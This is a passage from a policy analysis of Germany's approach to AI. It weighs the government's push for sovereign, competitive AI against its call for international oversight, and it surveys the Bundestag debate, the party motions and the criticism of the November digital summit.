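Germany's reasoning is a problem because it works equally well for every other country. France, Japan and India could each say that their own restraint would change nothing and that they need capable models to be heard. If ten countries each built the 2 gigawatts that Germany is aiming for, the total would be 20 gigawatts, more than 16 times the planned capacity at Abilene. Chinese developers are some months behind the Americans and can say that they too are only catching up. American politicians then cite China as the reason not to slow down, as Mike Johnson did in September when he opposed a moratorium.

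A defender of the German position would answer that most of this capacity would run software in factories, hospitals and offices, never train a frontier model, and so add little to the dangers the ministry described. That is true of industrial AI, but in his July interview Wildberger also asked for European systems that could compete at the technological frontier. If Europe succeeded, American and Chinese developers would face another competitor and have one more reason to hurry.

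Whether Germany can pursue both goals depends largely on what it means by "sovereign" AI. Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, an industry association, told Menhard that only open-source models and applications give users full control. Where the developer is based would matter much less for such models. In July, for example, Hugging Face ran a Chinese model on its own machines to analyse the attack. If sovereignty means being able to run good models that nobody can switch off, Germany can have much of it without racing anyone, though it would depend on foreign developers for each new version. If it means building Europe's own frontier models, it conflicts with a slowdown. According to Menhard, neither Wildberger nor other government representatives at the November digital summit explained which they meant.

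The other objection is that a government that wanted to avoid limits altogether could take the same position as Germany and lose nothing. The ministry said that effective oversight needs both the United States and China. Trump rejects global regulation, so that condition may not be met for years, and Germany can't change that on its own.

Conditions of this kind are still normal in arms control, because restraint can leave a country worse off if the other side does not hold back too, as in the invented example of two racing states. A serious condition differs from an excuse in how specific it is. During the Cold War, governments proposed how many missiles they would give up if the other side did the same. In the published accounts, the ministry has not said which limits Germany would accept for European developers if Washington and Beijing agreed to them.

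A government serious about oversight would also act without waiting for the US and China. Germany could press the EU to extend the AI Act to research models that never reach the market, and to require developers to seal their test environments. This would cost European companies very little, because few of them run such dangerous tests. It would not weaken Europe in a race either, since American developers would have to meet the same requirements to sell in the EU.

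The two aims are therefore compatible, but the government has done much more to pursue faster AI development than international oversight. It has set capacity targets for 2030 and asked parliament for money for digital infrastructure, but it has set no date or target for oversight. Critics can make a stronger case from this imbalance than from any contradiction in the government's reasoning.

### The debate in Germany

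On 25 September the Bundestag debated AI regulation at the request of the opposition Greens. The debate was an *Aktuelle Stunde*, a series of short speeches on a current subject that ends without a decision. Speakers from several parliamentary groups thanked the Greens for raising the subject, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) reported that members of several groups called for both more safety and greater independence in AI, so the digital ministry is not alone in combining the two.

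The parties emphasize different things, however, as their motions and questions during the year show:

- **Greens:** They want binding safety requirements and stronger state control of powerful, increasingly autonomous AI, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026). The first debate on their motion, on 13 November, was to last 30 minutes, as Hausding (2026), in *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, noted.
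- **Die Linke (the Left):** Its members focused on how AI affects society. Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026), in *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen*, wanted parliament to take those risks seriously, and a second motion opposed automated biometric recognition in public spaces.
- **AfD:** In June it proposed a national push to the top of the digital world, according to Hausding (2026), in *Anträge zur Künstlichen Intelligenz werden beraten*. In October it asked the government about the risks and limits of large language models, following the findings about Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026).
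- **CDU/CSU and SPD:** They govern together, so the law on the AI Act is the best guide to their common position. The complaints about too much regulation came from Wildberger and Jarzombek, who both belong to the CDU, and do not show what the Social Democrats think.

Chancellor Merz has supported both aims, but on separate occasions. He backed European technology in Evian in June, and an international institution in the appeal he signed in September.

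Outside parliament, the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which studies how digital technology changes society, interviewed Sebastian Koth, a researcher on digital markets, about why AI companies are demanding rules that could restrict them. In *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?* ("What is behind the call to slow AI development?"), the institute asks what political and economic interests are behind this apparent contradiction. The companies may want to keep their lead, which would justify the ministry's caution about Amodei's proposal.

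The motto of the government's digital summit in Berlin in early November was "safe, sovereign and competitive AI". Wildberger wanted Germany to become an "AI country" by 2030 and to bring the public along, according to Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026). Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, warned that European companies could lose access to the best American and Chinese models if governments treated AI as a weapon of war, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI als Kriegswaffe?* (2026). He called for Europe to go its own way. The June suspension makes his warning credible, although his company would profit if Europeans acted on it.

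Critics thought the summit left little room for people with doubts. Menhard reported that the organisers either did not invite civil society groups or moved them to side events, and that Wildberger wanted large-scale deregulation. Horstmann said the summit's discussion of AI had largely lacked substance and had offered no positive vision of how the technology could serve society. In her view, demanding more AI only to keep up in a global race produces justified scepticism and fear. She would have liked a debate on what Germany does and does not want to use AI for, and on how to protect democracy and security from its harmful effects.

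Kai Dittmann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, wanted more discussion of everyday subjects, such as whether people can reach a public office online and whether their privacy is safe when they do. He also objected that mainly chief executives explained, on a state-funded stage, who benefits from AI. His objection also applies to oversight. Wildberger had called for supervision independent of the companies, and groups such as Dittmann's are among the few in Germany with no AI products to sell.
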